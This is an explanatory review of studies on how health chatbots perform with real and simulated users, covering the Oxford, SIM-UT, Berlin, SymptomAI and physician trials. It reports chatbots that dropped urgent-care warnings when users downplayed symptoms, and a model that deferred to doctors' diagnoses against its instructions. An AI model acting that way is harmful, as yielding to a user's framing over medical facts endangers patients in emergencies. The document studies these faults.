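Simulated patients can expose a chatbot's faults even if they aren't typical of real users. In *MedDialBench*, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) deliberately made their patients difficult. They ran 7,225 conversations across five models, 85 cases and 17 versions of the patient's behavior. Diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 9.9 points when patients withheld information and by 22.4 points when they invented symptoms. Thorough questioning did not make up for the false information. Incoherent patients caused no significant loss of accuracy.

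This experiment would be hard to run with people, because the same patient would have to be honest in one conversation and lie in the next. However, the score depends on the model's own diagnosis, which no patient has to interpret. The experiment therefore leaves out the step from the chatbot's suggestions to the user's answer, where the Oxford participants lost about 35 points.

Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026), in *SIM-UT*, simulated users of three working WhatsApp services: a hearing health program in South Africa, a diabetes and lifestyle coach for women in Kenya, and a screening service for a lung rehabilitation program in India. They tested each service with Google's medical model MedGemma and with either ChatGPT or Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the users for up to ten exchanges per conversation and also scored the results.

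Each simulated user combined a persona with a situation. One persona is a Kenyan woman who mixes Swahili and English and can't afford the brown rice and oats that the chatbot keeps recommending. Local experts checked the personas against samples of real conversations. The researchers also told the simulated users to resist advice and play down their symptoms, because simulated users are otherwise too cooperative.

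Across more than 5,000 exchanges, all the underlying models showed a dangerous pattern in which the chatbot recognized an emergency at first but backed down when the user made light of the symptoms without adding new medical facts. In one conversation, a woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, then added that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot replied that this "can be normal" and dropped its advice to seek urgent care. The Kenyan service's chatbot initially stood by its warning in only two of nine such scenarios.

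Some of the faults were in the software around the model, so a test of the model alone would have missed them. One conversation closed automatically when the user politely acknowledged a warning about high blood pressure after childbirth. In another, a user wrote of "voices telling me to harm the baby", but the message went to the main menu because the previous step had ended the session.

After the developers rewrote the instructions and repaired the software, the Kenyan chatbots maintained their warnings in every scenario of this kind. In India, the number of users wrongly accepted into the exercise program fell from four to zero. In South Africa, the share of conversations that met the standard for clear communication rose from 42% to 97% with ChatGPT and from 26% to 95% with MedGemma. Each round of the South African tests took a few hours. Mittal and colleagues estimate that manual testing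 would have taken weeks or months.

The improvement is hard to measure exactly. The researchers added scenarios between rounds, so the first and last scores come from different tests. In the first three Kenyan rounds, the chatbot also carried over details from one simulated user to the next, and once addressed a farmer as a new mother. The lead authors work for UserTrace, the company that makes the testing tool. After the repairs, the South African chatbot still advised going to a clinic or pharmacy soon, rather than to emergency care, for a child with suspected meningitis.

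Simulated patients can reveal real faults in a chatbot's advice. A doctor can read the conversation about the unborn baby's movements and see that the advice was dangerous. A language model wrote the patient's messages, but a real woman could easily write the same ones. The simulation can't show how often real users would write such messages.

A clean result is weaker evidence than a failure. If a chatbot passes nine scenarios out of nine, its true failure rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as 28% (at that rate, it would pass all nine about one time in twenty). This calculation assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of real conversations, but SIM-UT's developers chose them and then fixed the chatbots when they failed. Mittal and colleagues accept that simulation reduces but does not eliminate the faults that reach real users, and they recommend monitoring chatbots after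 release.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers compare products broadly with simulators, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the conclusions hold. In the Oxford study, even a small trial with real users would probably have revealed the problem. With 100 users, the margin of error around their 33.5% is about nine points, much smaller than the 27-point gap between that result and the simulated users' 60.7%.

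## Does the gap appear with other users and newer models?

The Oxford participants used models from 2024, and the most common objection to the result is that chatbots have improved a lot since then. Bean and colleagues expect newer and specialized models to score higher on medical benchmarks, and they describe their results as a "lower bound on performance". But they write that it is unclear whether the gains will reach real users or "only emphasize the gap". Rebecca Payne writes in her Gavi article that studies using newer versions for patient triage suggest the same problems remain.

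Payne's answer is weaker than it sounds, because triage can be tested without users. In the test of ChatGPT Health, for example, the researchers pasted in the cases themselves. "Lower bound" is also too strong. It would be accurate only if a better model could never leave its users worse off, and in the Oxford study the models that did better on their own brought their users no visible benefit.

Better medical knowledge could help newer models more with choosing care than with naming conditions. The 2024 models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of the full scenarios, so perfect knowledge could add only about five percentage points. To help users name more conditions, a newer model would mainly have to draw out missing details or make its best suggestion easier to recognize. The 2024 models chose the right care only 56.3% of the time. Newer models have reached about 80% on a different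 set of cases with four levels of care.

### Trials of newer models with the public

A trial in which members of the public use a newer model on written cases would test the objection most directly. At least two teams in China have registered such a trial, but neither appears to have published results.

Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan ran the larger trial, registered as NCT07250516. According to its registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 people each read one of 48 short cases, listed up to three possible causes and chose one of four levels of care. They then used either DeepSeek (V3 or R1) or a search engine and answered again. The researchers also gave the cases to four models working alone and to 33 experienced general physicians. If the two groups were equal in size,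 the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 2.5 points, half that of the Oxford study. Syfrah (2025), another copy of the entry, gives the trial dates as April 27 to July 1, 2025, but the team submitted the registration only in November, so the registration does not show that they chose their outcomes before seeing the data. They excluded anyone in the search group who finished in under three minutes and anyone in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. This could favor DeepSeek, since someone who rushed through in four minutes would be counted in the search group but not in the DeepSeek group.

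The second trial could show whether users can learn to give a chatbot better information. Capital Medical University in Beijing planned to have 525 people use ChatGPT, Gemini or sources without AI, according to Tundra Space's *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026). Some would first spend about three minutes learning to describe symptoms along six dimensions, which the researchers based partly on how doctors take a medical history. Much like the Oxford study, the trial would measure whether people identify relevant conditions and red flags and what care they choose. It would also measure mental workload.

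The team planned to finish on July 20, 2026. If it divided the participants evenly among six groups, each would have about 88 people and a margin of error of around ten points. The trial could therefore detect a large benefit from the lesson but might miss a moderate one.

### The Berlin trial

An older trial from Berlin provides evidence on what people do with advice once they have it, which is one part of the problem. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with Ada, a symptom checker (an app that assesses symptoms and recommends where to seek care). The 600 participants lived in Germany and took part between March 14 and 16, 2024, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4o. The trial therefore adds evidence about other users and another health system, but not about newer models.

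Each participant read one of 27 cases written by real patients who were deciding whether to seek care and looking for help online. The cases therefore contain what a patient thought worth mentioning, whereas the Oxford scenarios were written by doctors. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the symptoms at home. They then saw advice from one of the two systems and chose again. They earned €0.53 for about four minutes' work and another €0.06 if their final answer was right.

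Participants in the Berlin trial did not type anything into either system. The researchers gave ChatGPT the whole case, with a fixed question about how urgent it was and whether to see a doctor. For Ada, three people entered each case independently, and participants saw the majority result. The Oxford participants lost information both when they described the case and when they turned the reply into an answer. The Berlin trial tests only the second step.

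Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada (P < 0.001). With ChatGPT, it went from 54.8% to 54.2%, a change that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.79). The trial had no group that answered twice without advice, so part of the improvement with Ada could come from thinking about the case again. But the ChatGPT group also answered twice, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

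The percentages that Kopka and colleagues report for each type of case imply these numbers of correct answers:

| Right level of care | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 14 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 15 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| See a doctor | 130 of 157 | 131 of 157 | 129 of 154 | 132 of 154 |
| Self-care | 16 of 122 | 45 of 122 | 20 of 123 | 10 of 123 |
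| All cases | 160 of 301 | 194 of 301 | 164 of 299 | 162 of 299 |

Almost all of Ada's benefit came from people who learned they could safely stay at home. ChatGPT's average stayed flat because, after seeing its advice, participants made eight more correct choices in cases that needed a doctor or emergency care but ten fewer in cases that did not. Participants did better in emergencies after using either system, but with 22 people in each group, neither improvement was statistically significant.

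ChatGPT made people more cautious overall. Of the 50 participants who changed their answer after reading its advice, 39 chose more urgent care and 11 chose less. With Ada, 32 chose more urgent care and 48 chose less. The Berlin trial found significant evidence of this caution in the drop in correct self-care choices (P < 0.001), but the Oxford study found no significant evidence of it.

Whether this counts as harm depends on how serious each mistake is. An unnecessary appointment and a missed emergency count equally in the trial's main score, so ChatGPT's advice could have made people safer without making them more accurate. The trial included too few emergencies to determine whether it did.

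### How good was ChatGPT's own advice?

The flat result with ChatGPT could mean that people failed to use good advice or that the advice wasn't good enough to help. Kopka and colleagues don't report how often ChatGPT was right on their cases, but other evidence from the same group gives a rough idea.

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of how well apps, language models and members of the public choose a level of care. The models were right in 94.1% of cases that needed a doctor but not urgently and 66.7% of emergencies, but in only 10.8% of self-care cases, because they told nearly everyone to see a doctor. Members of the public did better on self-care cases, getting 35.6% right.

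If ChatGPT performed at those rates in the Berlin trial, its overall accuracy on the trial's mix of cases would have been

(0.108 × 123 + 0.941 × 154 + 0.667 × 22) / 299 = 57.8%.

ChatGPT was probably right more than 66.7% of the time in the emergencies, since 20 of 22 participants chose correctly after reading its advice. Even if it got every emergency right, its overall accuracy would rise only to about 60%. Participants were right 54.8% of the time before they saw any advice, so following ChatGPT in every case would have raised their accuracy by only three to five percentage points. Someone who always chose to see a doctor would have been right 52% of the time.

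This estimate uses rates from other studies and several models, so it could be off by several points. But if it is roughly right, poor advice on self-care explains the flat result better than people's reluctance to listen does. Ada's advice was right in 19 of the 27 cases (70%), and its users gained 11 of the 17 points available.

A newer model would not necessarily do better. ChatGPT Health also rarely recognized that a patient could stay at home when it had only symptoms and history. A model that is more accurate overall but equally cautious about minor complaints could produce the same flat result in the same trial.

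Ada's success is also weak evidence about symptom checkers in general. Kopka and colleagues chose Ada because it was one of the best in earlier tests, and the review found that individual symptom checkers ranged in accuracy from 11.5% to 90.0%. People using Ada at home would have to enter their own symptoms, and even small differences in what they enter can change its recommendation.

Kopka and colleagues conclude that people often ignored wrong advice, especially from ChatGPT, but the numbers behind this claim are inconsistent. The article reports that 63 of 170 people switched to the right answer after starting with a wrong one and receiving correct advice from Ada, but only 141 people in the Ada group started with a wrong answer. It gives the equivalent figure for ChatGPT as 38 of 52, or 57%, but 38 of 52 is 73%. The reported rates also contradict the claim about ChatGPT, since 72% of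 people kept a right answer against wrong advice from Ada, compared with 61% for ChatGPT. The before-and-after totals are consistent, so this problem affects the explanation more than the main result.

The researchers also interviewed 24 people, mostly from their own social networks, who described their thoughts while using one of the systems. Some dismissed ChatGPT's replies as generic. "That's the kind of answer you would write in a guide," one said of advice to see a doctor if the symptoms got worse. Several liked that Ada gave numbers with its suggestions, such as how many people out of 100 with those symptoms have a given condition.

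Others felt overwhelmed by a list of very different diagnoses and decided to see a doctor quickly to settle the question. One participant had been fairly sure the case was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. The Oxford participants faced similar lists, and the Berlin interviews suggest that such lists could push people toward more urgent care even when the model had not recommended it.

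### Trials with doctors

Doctors can describe a case properly and judge a diagnosis for themselves. If the gap came only from patients' lack of medical knowledge, it should disappear when doctors use the models.

In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, ordinary GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic score of 92%. Physicians who could use it did not diagnose significantly better than physicians with conventional resources, whose median score was 74%. The researchers suggested that the doctors lacked skill and experience in prompting the model.

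Several members of that team then tried a different design in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). Seventy US physicians used a version of GPT-4 that had been given detailed instructions on how to work with a doctor. The doctor and the model each analyzed the case. The system then drew up a table of the points on which they agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. One group of doctors saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and the other group answered first. The cases and scoring were the same as in the 2024 study.

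Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after seeing it. The score with conventional resources was 75%. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted doctors. (The abstract gives 90%, apparently the median.)

The 75% baseline is the second group's average score before those doctors saw the model's analysis, so their improvement includes any benefit from reconsidering the case. The other group answered only after seeing the analysis and still scored about ten points above the baseline, so reconsidering can't explain their result.

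Everett and colleagues credit their design with the improvement because GPT-4 alone did about as well in both trials. This is plausible but hard to confirm, since the trials had different participants. In the 2024 trial, 32% of the doctors were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in the later one. A direct test would randomly assign doctors to the ordinary or the tailored version of the chatbot.

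The doctors also had an advantage over the Oxford participants because a facilitator showed them how to copy the whole case into the system, which gave the model the full history, examination and test results. As in Berlin, the trial measures what people do with advice from a well-informed model. It can't show how well doctors would do if they had to question a patient first, and Everett and colleagues acknowledge that the cases leave out this step.

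Among doctors who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the model's analysis and fell in 8%. The doctors' answers also influenced the model, although it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, but 3% when the model had gone first.

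This finding also matters for patients, since several Oxford participants asked about a cause they already had in mind. A model that leans toward the user's idea would be less likely to suggest a better one. Patients might do better to describe their symptoms first and mention their theory only after the model replies.

### When a citation makes bad advice convincing

Doctors also benefited from a newer model in an August 2026 study, but the feature that helped them accept good advice also made bad advice harder to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, which searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. CORA ran on Meta's Llama 4 Scout in this experiment. The 46 participants, who all worked in dermatology, answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each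 question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's choice and its sources and could change their answer.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. CORA alone was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions for which the article gives enough information to calculate its accuracy, so the doctors' score with CORA again fell between their unaided score and the model's.

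The doctors also judged whether each source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, the doctor switched in 76.9% of cases where a citation seemed to support CORA's answer and in 34.0% of cases where none did. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor resisted its advice in 8 of 23 cases with apparent support and in 23 of 25 cases without it.

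These last numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign convincing sources to answers, so the wrong answers that had them may have been more plausible anyway. Still, the doctors had specialist training and had just checked the citations, and they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of those 23 cases. Members of the public would probably find it harder to notice when a real medical source does not support the advice attached to it.

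Other trials also suggest that a persuasive reply can mislead doctors. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not restore their accuracy. It also cites two 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians with language models did better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures. The size of the benefit varied widely, and there was a substantial risk that studies finding no benefit had gone unpublished.

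### Larger gains on unfamiliar diseases

The largest benefit came in a trial with medical students. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students used a language model and 34 did not. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, the patient had granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. Of the students with a model, 85.3% put that diagnosis first, while none of those without one did.

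The students were typically in their eighth semester, so they knew which findings mattered and could make sense of the model's suggestions. The diseases were also hard for them to identify unaided, whereas the Oxford scenarios described common illnesses that the control group could often identify from its usual sources. A chatbot can help more when people are unlikely to find the answer without it. The student trial can't show whether members of the public would benefit in the same way, because they might not recognize the right diagnosis when they saw it.

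In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a system that combines the reasoning of several language models, in a study of rare diseases with 23 physicians and 1,287 cases. Both the system alone and the physicians who used it outperformed unaided physicians, but the researchers conclude that effective collaboration requires more than giving physicians the model's outputs.

### When does advice improve a decision?

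"Does AI help?" can mean whether people do better with AI than without it, or whether people and AI together do better than either alone. The second standard is much harder to meet. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, applied it to 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

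The difference was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) in Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI brought gains when the people outperformed the AI and losses when the AI outperformed the people. One likely reason is that a person who is better at the task can use the good parts of the advice and ignore the rest, while a person who is worse at it will often overrule the AI when it is right.

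These losses are relative to the AI alone, so people can still do much better with AI than without it. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents find new studies and update the results, now covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone there by 0.53 on the same scale. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

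The trials with doctors and with Ada fit this pattern. Advice raised people's accuracy, but not to the level of the system that gave it.

| Who received advice | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy with advice | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public, Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% | 70% |
| Members of the public, ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% | 58% to 60% (estimated) |
| Doctors, GPT-4's analysis first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
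| Doctors, own answer first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Dermatology doctors, CORA | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

People gained more than half of the available improvement when the system advising them was clearly better than they were. In the Oxford study, chatbot users gained only about one of the 14 points available on dispositions and did worse than the control group at naming conditions.

Every system in the table received the full case, while the Oxford participants had to describe it themselves. The Berlin participants, also members of the public, made good use of Ada's advice, so a lack of medical training alone can't explain the Oxford result. But their task was easier, because they had to accept or reject one clear recommendation rather than pick the right illness out of a conversation.

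People may also need to learn when to trust a system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that most had not told participants whether their decisions were right. When participants received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, people and AI together tended to outperform either alone. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse. The studies also differed in other ways, so the researchers call for experiments that vary the feedback directly.

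People who consult a chatbot at home seldom get clear feedback on its advice. Most headaches go away whatever the chatbot recommends, so someone who follows its advice to rest and then recovers may come to trust it without learning whether it would recognize a brain hemorrhage.

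## A chatbot that asks the questions: Google's SymptomAI study

Participants in the Oxford study often left out important symptoms, and Bean and colleagues expect that medical chatbots will need to interview patients as skillfully as doctors do. If they are right, a chatbot that interviews the user well should find the right diagnosis more often than one that lets the user lead.

Google has tested this with thousands of people, who discussed their own symptoms with a chatbot (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, *SymptomAI*, released in May 2026). The study therefore also bears on a common objection to the Oxford result, that the Oxford participants were paid to act out illnesses they did not have.

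### Five versions of one chatbot

The researchers recruited American owners of Fitbit activity trackers, which Google makes, through a notification in the Fitbit app. The study ran from June 2025 to April 2026, and participants were unpaid. About 40,000 people enrolled, and 13,917 completed at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of SymptomAI, which all ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash but had different instructions.

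| Version | Questions | Possible diagnoses | P value against the user-led version |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-led | Whatever the model would normally ask | A list of no set length | |
| Fixed | Eight standard medical questions | Five, at the end | 0.003 |
| Flexible | The same topics, in the model's own words | Five, at the end | < 0.001 |
| Own questions, running list | The model's choice | Five after every message | 0.003 |
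| Own questions, final list | The model's choice | Five, at the end | 0.022 |

The standard questions are those medical students learn to ask. They cover where the symptoms are, when they began, how bad they are, how often they occur, what makes them better or worse, whether the patient has other illnesses or risk factors, and how the symptoms affect daily life. All four interviewing versions could ask at most two questions at a time.

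The user-led version could ask questions too, but it wasn't required to keep asking until it got answers. Breda and colleagues reprint one conversation that was probably with this version, since the others were limited to two questions per message. The participant's first message was just "Fatigue". The chatbot replied with five questions at once, which made it easy to skip most of them, and the participant answered "Headache". It asked five more about the headache, and the participant said only that the fatigue had lasted about a year and sometimes interfered with daily life. The chatbot then listed broad causes such as anemia, thyroid disorders and heart disease, and gave advice on sleep and diet. The participant reported a diagnosis of Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid.

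The researchers' example of a good conversation supports their case less well, because the participant's opening message already contained the main clues: an urgent need to urinate, lower abdominal pain and cloudy urine. After four rounds of questions, the chatbot put a urinary tract infection at the top of its list, which matched the reported diagnosis, but the interview may not have added much.

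### How much did the interview help?

Participants could report a diagnosis from a doctor or other healthcare provider straight after the conversation, or two weeks later if they had not yet seen one. By the end of the study, 1,228 people had reported a usable diagnosis. Three family physicians reviewed the 517 of these cases available when the review began. A version of SymptomAI counted as correct if the reported diagnosis was among its first five suggestions.

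Breda and colleagues report that the interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one, but they don't say whether this is in percentage points or a relative increase. The interviewing versions were right about 75% of the time, so the user-led version scored about 47% if the difference is in points, or about 59% if it is relative (75 / 1.2757).

The significance tests give some indication of how much the user-led version differed from the others. The two versions with standard questions were right 77.51% of the time and the two that chose their own questions 72.07% (P = 0.235). Those figures fit 162 correct lists out of 209 and 160 out of 222, which leaves 86 user-led conversations among the 517. If the user-led version had been right in 59% of those 86, comparing it with a version that scored 72% would give a P value of about 0.07. The reported P values for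 the two versions that chose their own questions are 0.003 and 0.022, so the real difference must have been larger.

A score of 47%, by contrast, gives a P value of about 0.0006, which is lower than either reported value. That score would match the reported values if the tests included only about 40 user-led conversations, which is possible if the researchers left some out. A score of 59% would match them only if there were more user-led conversations than cases in the whole review. The study therefore more likely meant percentage points, but the published figures aren't enough to be sure.

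Part of the improvement may come from the instructions for listing diagnoses. The interviewing versions had to offer five diagnoses, while the user-led version could stop at two or three. As in the Oxford study, a longer list has more chances to match. The versions that chose their own questions were also told to prefer specific diagnoses, and a vague answer such as "thyroid disorders" would probably not count as a match for Hashimoto's disease. Google is making the de-identified conversations available to qualified researchers, who could separate these effects by having one model list exactly five diagnoses from every transcript.

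It is also unclear whether standard questions work better than questions the model chooses. Breda and colleagues call the two approaches comparable because the 5.4-point difference was not significant. But with groups of this size, the margin of error is about eight points, so the standard questions could be anywhere from three points worse to nearly 14 points better.

Judging by the P values from comparisons with the user-led version, the version that updated its list of possible causes after every message did at least as well as the one that waited until the end. That could matter because many real users leave after one reply, so they get a list only if the chatbot offers one straight away.

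### What the comparison with doctors measures

Two of the three physicians read each transcript, with SymptomAI's diagnoses removed, and each wrote a list of five diagnoses without looking anything up. The third physician ranked those two lists and SymptomAI's without knowing who had written them. SymptomAI's list came first in 53.3% of cases, according to *SymptomAI*, a summary on Google's research blog (Breda and Sunshine, 2026). By chance, it would have come first in 33% of cases.

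The third physician then saw the participant's reported diagnosis and marked where it appeared on each list. SymptomAI was more accurate, with an odds ratio of 2.56. This ratio comes from a paired test, which ignores cases where both lists were right or both were wrong. In the remaining cases, SymptomAI's list was the correct one 72% of the time (2.56 / 3.56).

The physicians had to work from an interview they had not conducted. A doctor who suspected a thyroid problem could not ask the tired participant about weight gain or feeling cold, and could not examine anyone. When the physicians were confident in their own lists, they and SymptomAI did about equally well. SymptomAI did better when they were neutral or doubtful, which is when a doctor would normally ask another question.

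Breda and colleagues think this limitation had only a subtle effect, because SymptomAI also did better on transcripts that the physicians considered complete enough for a diagnosis. That answers part of the objection. The experiment is good evidence that a model can use an incomplete medical history, but it still doesn't show whether the model takes a better history than a doctor would.

### The panel that never used the chatbot

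Fitbit owners are not typical of the public, and 68% of those who completed a conversation were women. To see whether the results held more widely, the team used data from 1,509 people recruited through Toluna, a survey company. Each had received $4 to fill in a questionnaire about an illness that a healthcare provider had already diagnosed. The researchers rearranged these answers to look like a chat, since the participants had never talked to SymptomAI.

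According to the article's text, the model's lists contained the reported diagnosis for 72.6% of the panel and 77.7% of the Fitbit group, but its table gives 80.0% and 75.2%. It isn't clear which group the model was more accurate for, but its accuracy for both was roughly the same as that of the interviewing versions in the main comparison.

The panel's results are therefore weak evidence of how the general public would do with an interviewing chatbot. They do suggest that a plain questionnaire can give a model much of the information it needs, although the panel members already knew their diagnosis, which may have shaped what they wrote. A company could have users fill in a questionnaire before they use its chatbot, without training the model to interview anyone.

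Although all panel members answered the same questionnaire, the model was more accurate for those with advanced degrees and those who felt confident about finding and understanding health information. The difference must therefore come from who they were, what was wrong with them or how they answered.

### Why 75% can't be compared with 34.5%

Breda and colleagues cite the Oxford result as a reason to test chatbots on real users and describe their study as the first to do so for symptom assessment at a population scale. In the Oxford study, people in the best chatbot group named a relevant condition themselves 34.5% of the time, while in the SymptomAI study the diagnosis was somewhere on the chatbot's list 75% of the time. Because these figures measure different things, we can't conclude from them that interviewing raised accuracy.

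The nearest Oxford figure is 68.6%, the share of chats in which a model mentioned a relevant condition. The two figures still come from different tests, because an Oxford model could match any condition on the doctors' merged list, while SymptomAI had to match one particular diagnosis but had five attempts.

SymptomAI therefore tests a way to reduce the errors that occur when the model lacks information, but not the errors users make when they draw conclusions from its suggestions. Breda and colleagues did not score what participants believed after reading the list, or whether they chose the right level of care.

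Across all 1,228 cases, including the user-led conversations, SymptomAI's first five suggestions included the reported diagnosis 66.9% of the time. Someone who always believed the top suggestion would have been right in only 39.7% of cases, and someone who picked one of the five at random in about 13%. If SymptomAI's users were no better than the Oxford participants at choosing from a model's suggestions, most of them would have ended up with the wrong idea of what they had, even after a good interview.

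### Whose diagnosis, and whose study?

Breda and colleagues treated the diagnosis each participant reported getting from a healthcare provider as the correct answer. They cite an estimate that 10% to 15% of clinical encounters lead to a diagnostic error, so some of those providers will have been wrong. Some participants will also have misremembered what they were told. Both kinds of mistake would usually make SymptomAI look less accurate than it was.

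Other features of the study's design could make SymptomAI look more accurate than it is. Participants who already had a diagnosis may have known which symptoms went with it, unlike undiagnosed people. Those who saw a doctor afterwards had read SymptomAI's list first and could have brought it to the appointment, where it might have influenced the doctor's diagnosis.

The researchers also removed conversations with fewer than ten words from the user, and used a Gemini model to remove those with too little information for any medical assessment. This is reasonable for a comparison with doctors, who also need enough information to make a diagnosis. But the Oxford team found that people saying too little was a large part of the problem, and it counted everyone who finished. The 75% is therefore an estimate for people who persevered, gave the chatbot enough information and later reported a diagnosis.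 They may not be typical of the 40,000 who enrolled.

The filtering could also bias the comparison between versions, because random assignment protects that comparison only as long as similar people remain in each group. If repeated questions drove away impatient people, the interviewing versions would have kept the more forthcoming ones. If more of the user-led version's conversations contained too little information to assess, removing them would have hidden some of its failures.

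Everyone who wrote the article worked at Google Research or Google DeepMind during the study. Google makes the chatbot, its underlying model, the tracker and the Gemini model that scored the cases the physicians did not review. The physicians didn't know which list was SymptomAI's when they ranked the lists, which helps protect against bias. But Google chose the user-led version used for comparison, an older Gemini model with almost no instructions. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT now asks far more follow-up questions than it did in the Oxford study, so the benefit of a structured interview over a current chatbot may be smaller than the study found.

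Newer models may also be better interviewers, but this study can't show it. When the researchers gave the existing transcripts to later versions of Gemini, the diagnoses improved only slightly. Like the physicians, those models had only the answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had obtained. The small improvement suggests that, once the interviews were over, missing information limited the diagnoses more than the model's medical knowledge did.

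### Do real symptoms change the result?

After small pilot studies, Bean and colleagues rewrote their scenarios from the third person to the second to try to make them feel personal to participants.

A written scenario can't give participants information beyond the text. If a chatbot asks whether the pain gets worse when you press on the spot, a person with a real stomach ache can press and find out, while an Oxford participant could only check whether the scenario mentioned it. Written cases may underestimate how much good questions help. But the Oxford participants also had an easier task than real patients in one way, because every important symptom was on the screen in a doctor's words. A real patient has to notice a symptom, remember when it started and find words for it.

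In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked whether people have the same trouble giving context about their own health concerns as the Oxford participants had with invented ones. They developed Wayfinding AI, a Google chatbot that asks for details before settling on an answer. One version of SymptomAI is based on it. In interviews, 33 people with their own health questions tried various prototypes. They valued being asked for details, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

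In a further experiment, 130 people used both Wayfinding AI and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated Wayfinding AI as more helpful and better tailored to their situation. This may be partly due to the screen layout, since Wayfinding AI showed its best answer so far in a separate column beside the questions. Sayres and colleagues measured what people liked but not whether the answers were correct. In the Oxford study, people liked GPT-4o but did no better with it. Still, these participants were willing to sit through an interview, which is necessary for it to be useful.

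The SymptomAI study reports accuracy scores, which the Wayfinding study lacks, and its tracker data provide some physical evidence that participants were really ill. The chatbot classified 1,546 people as having a respiratory infection. In the days before their conversations, their sleeping heart rate and time awake at night had shifted from their usual levels. These changes can't confirm a particular diagnosis, but pretending to be ill would not produce them.

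The interviewing versions did much better than the user-led version, even though participants had real symptoms. Unless the longer lists explain most of that difference, people leave out important details even about their own illnesses, which suggests that acting did not cause the Oxford participants' omissions. The Würzburg experiment, which included people who had the symptoms at the time, supports this conclusion.

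The objection is stronger for emergencies. People who respond to a notification in a fitness app are unlikely to be having one, and when Google Research tested its interviewing system AMIE on patients with booked appointments, it included only non-emergency complaints and had a physician watching. In an emergency, fear might make some people more thorough, but others might be in too much pain to type, or might play down the symptom that worries them most.

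A long interview could be risky for someone in that state. SymptomAI's instructions placed the recommendation to seek immediate care after the final diagnosis, which could come as late as the sixth exchange. The student with the sudden headache would need that advice as soon as he said how quickly the pain came on.

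## Should health chatbots be tested with real users before release?

Bean and colleagues recommend "systematic human user testing to evaluate interactive capabilities" before chatbots go into public use in healthcare. The testers should be real people from varied backgrounds. They would start with written scenarios, and the tests could become increasingly realistic once chatbots do well on those. Bean and colleagues ask developers, policymakers and regulators to "consider" this testing, but they don't propose a law or a pass mark.

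In the university's press release, Bean and colleagues call more bluntly for real-world tests before deployment and compare these tests to clinical trials of new medicines.

Neither text defines deployment. It could mean a health service offering a chatbot to its patients, or it could include general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT that also answer health questions. The case for testing is easier to make for a health service. If the NHS made a chatbot its first point of contact, it would be sending people there who might otherwise have used the NHS website, and the Oxford control group, using such sources, did better at naming conditions than the chatbot users.

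A health service can also require evidence from tests with users before it buys a chatbot. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) already assesses whether new digital technologies are useful for the NHS, according to a summary from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). NICE could ask for results from these tests without waiting for a new law. General chatbots have no such buyer, so a requirement for them would have to come from a regulator or the companies.

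### How far the comparison with drug trials holds

A drug that kills bacteria in a dish may not help a patient, and the only way to find out is to test it in patients. Similarly, the models in the Oxford study had medical knowledge that did not reach their users. Trials of drugs and chatbots both need a comparison group, because many people recover without the drug or choose the right care without the chatbot. Drug developers begin with small, closely watched trials, and Bean and colleagues similarly suggest starting chatbot tests with scenarios.

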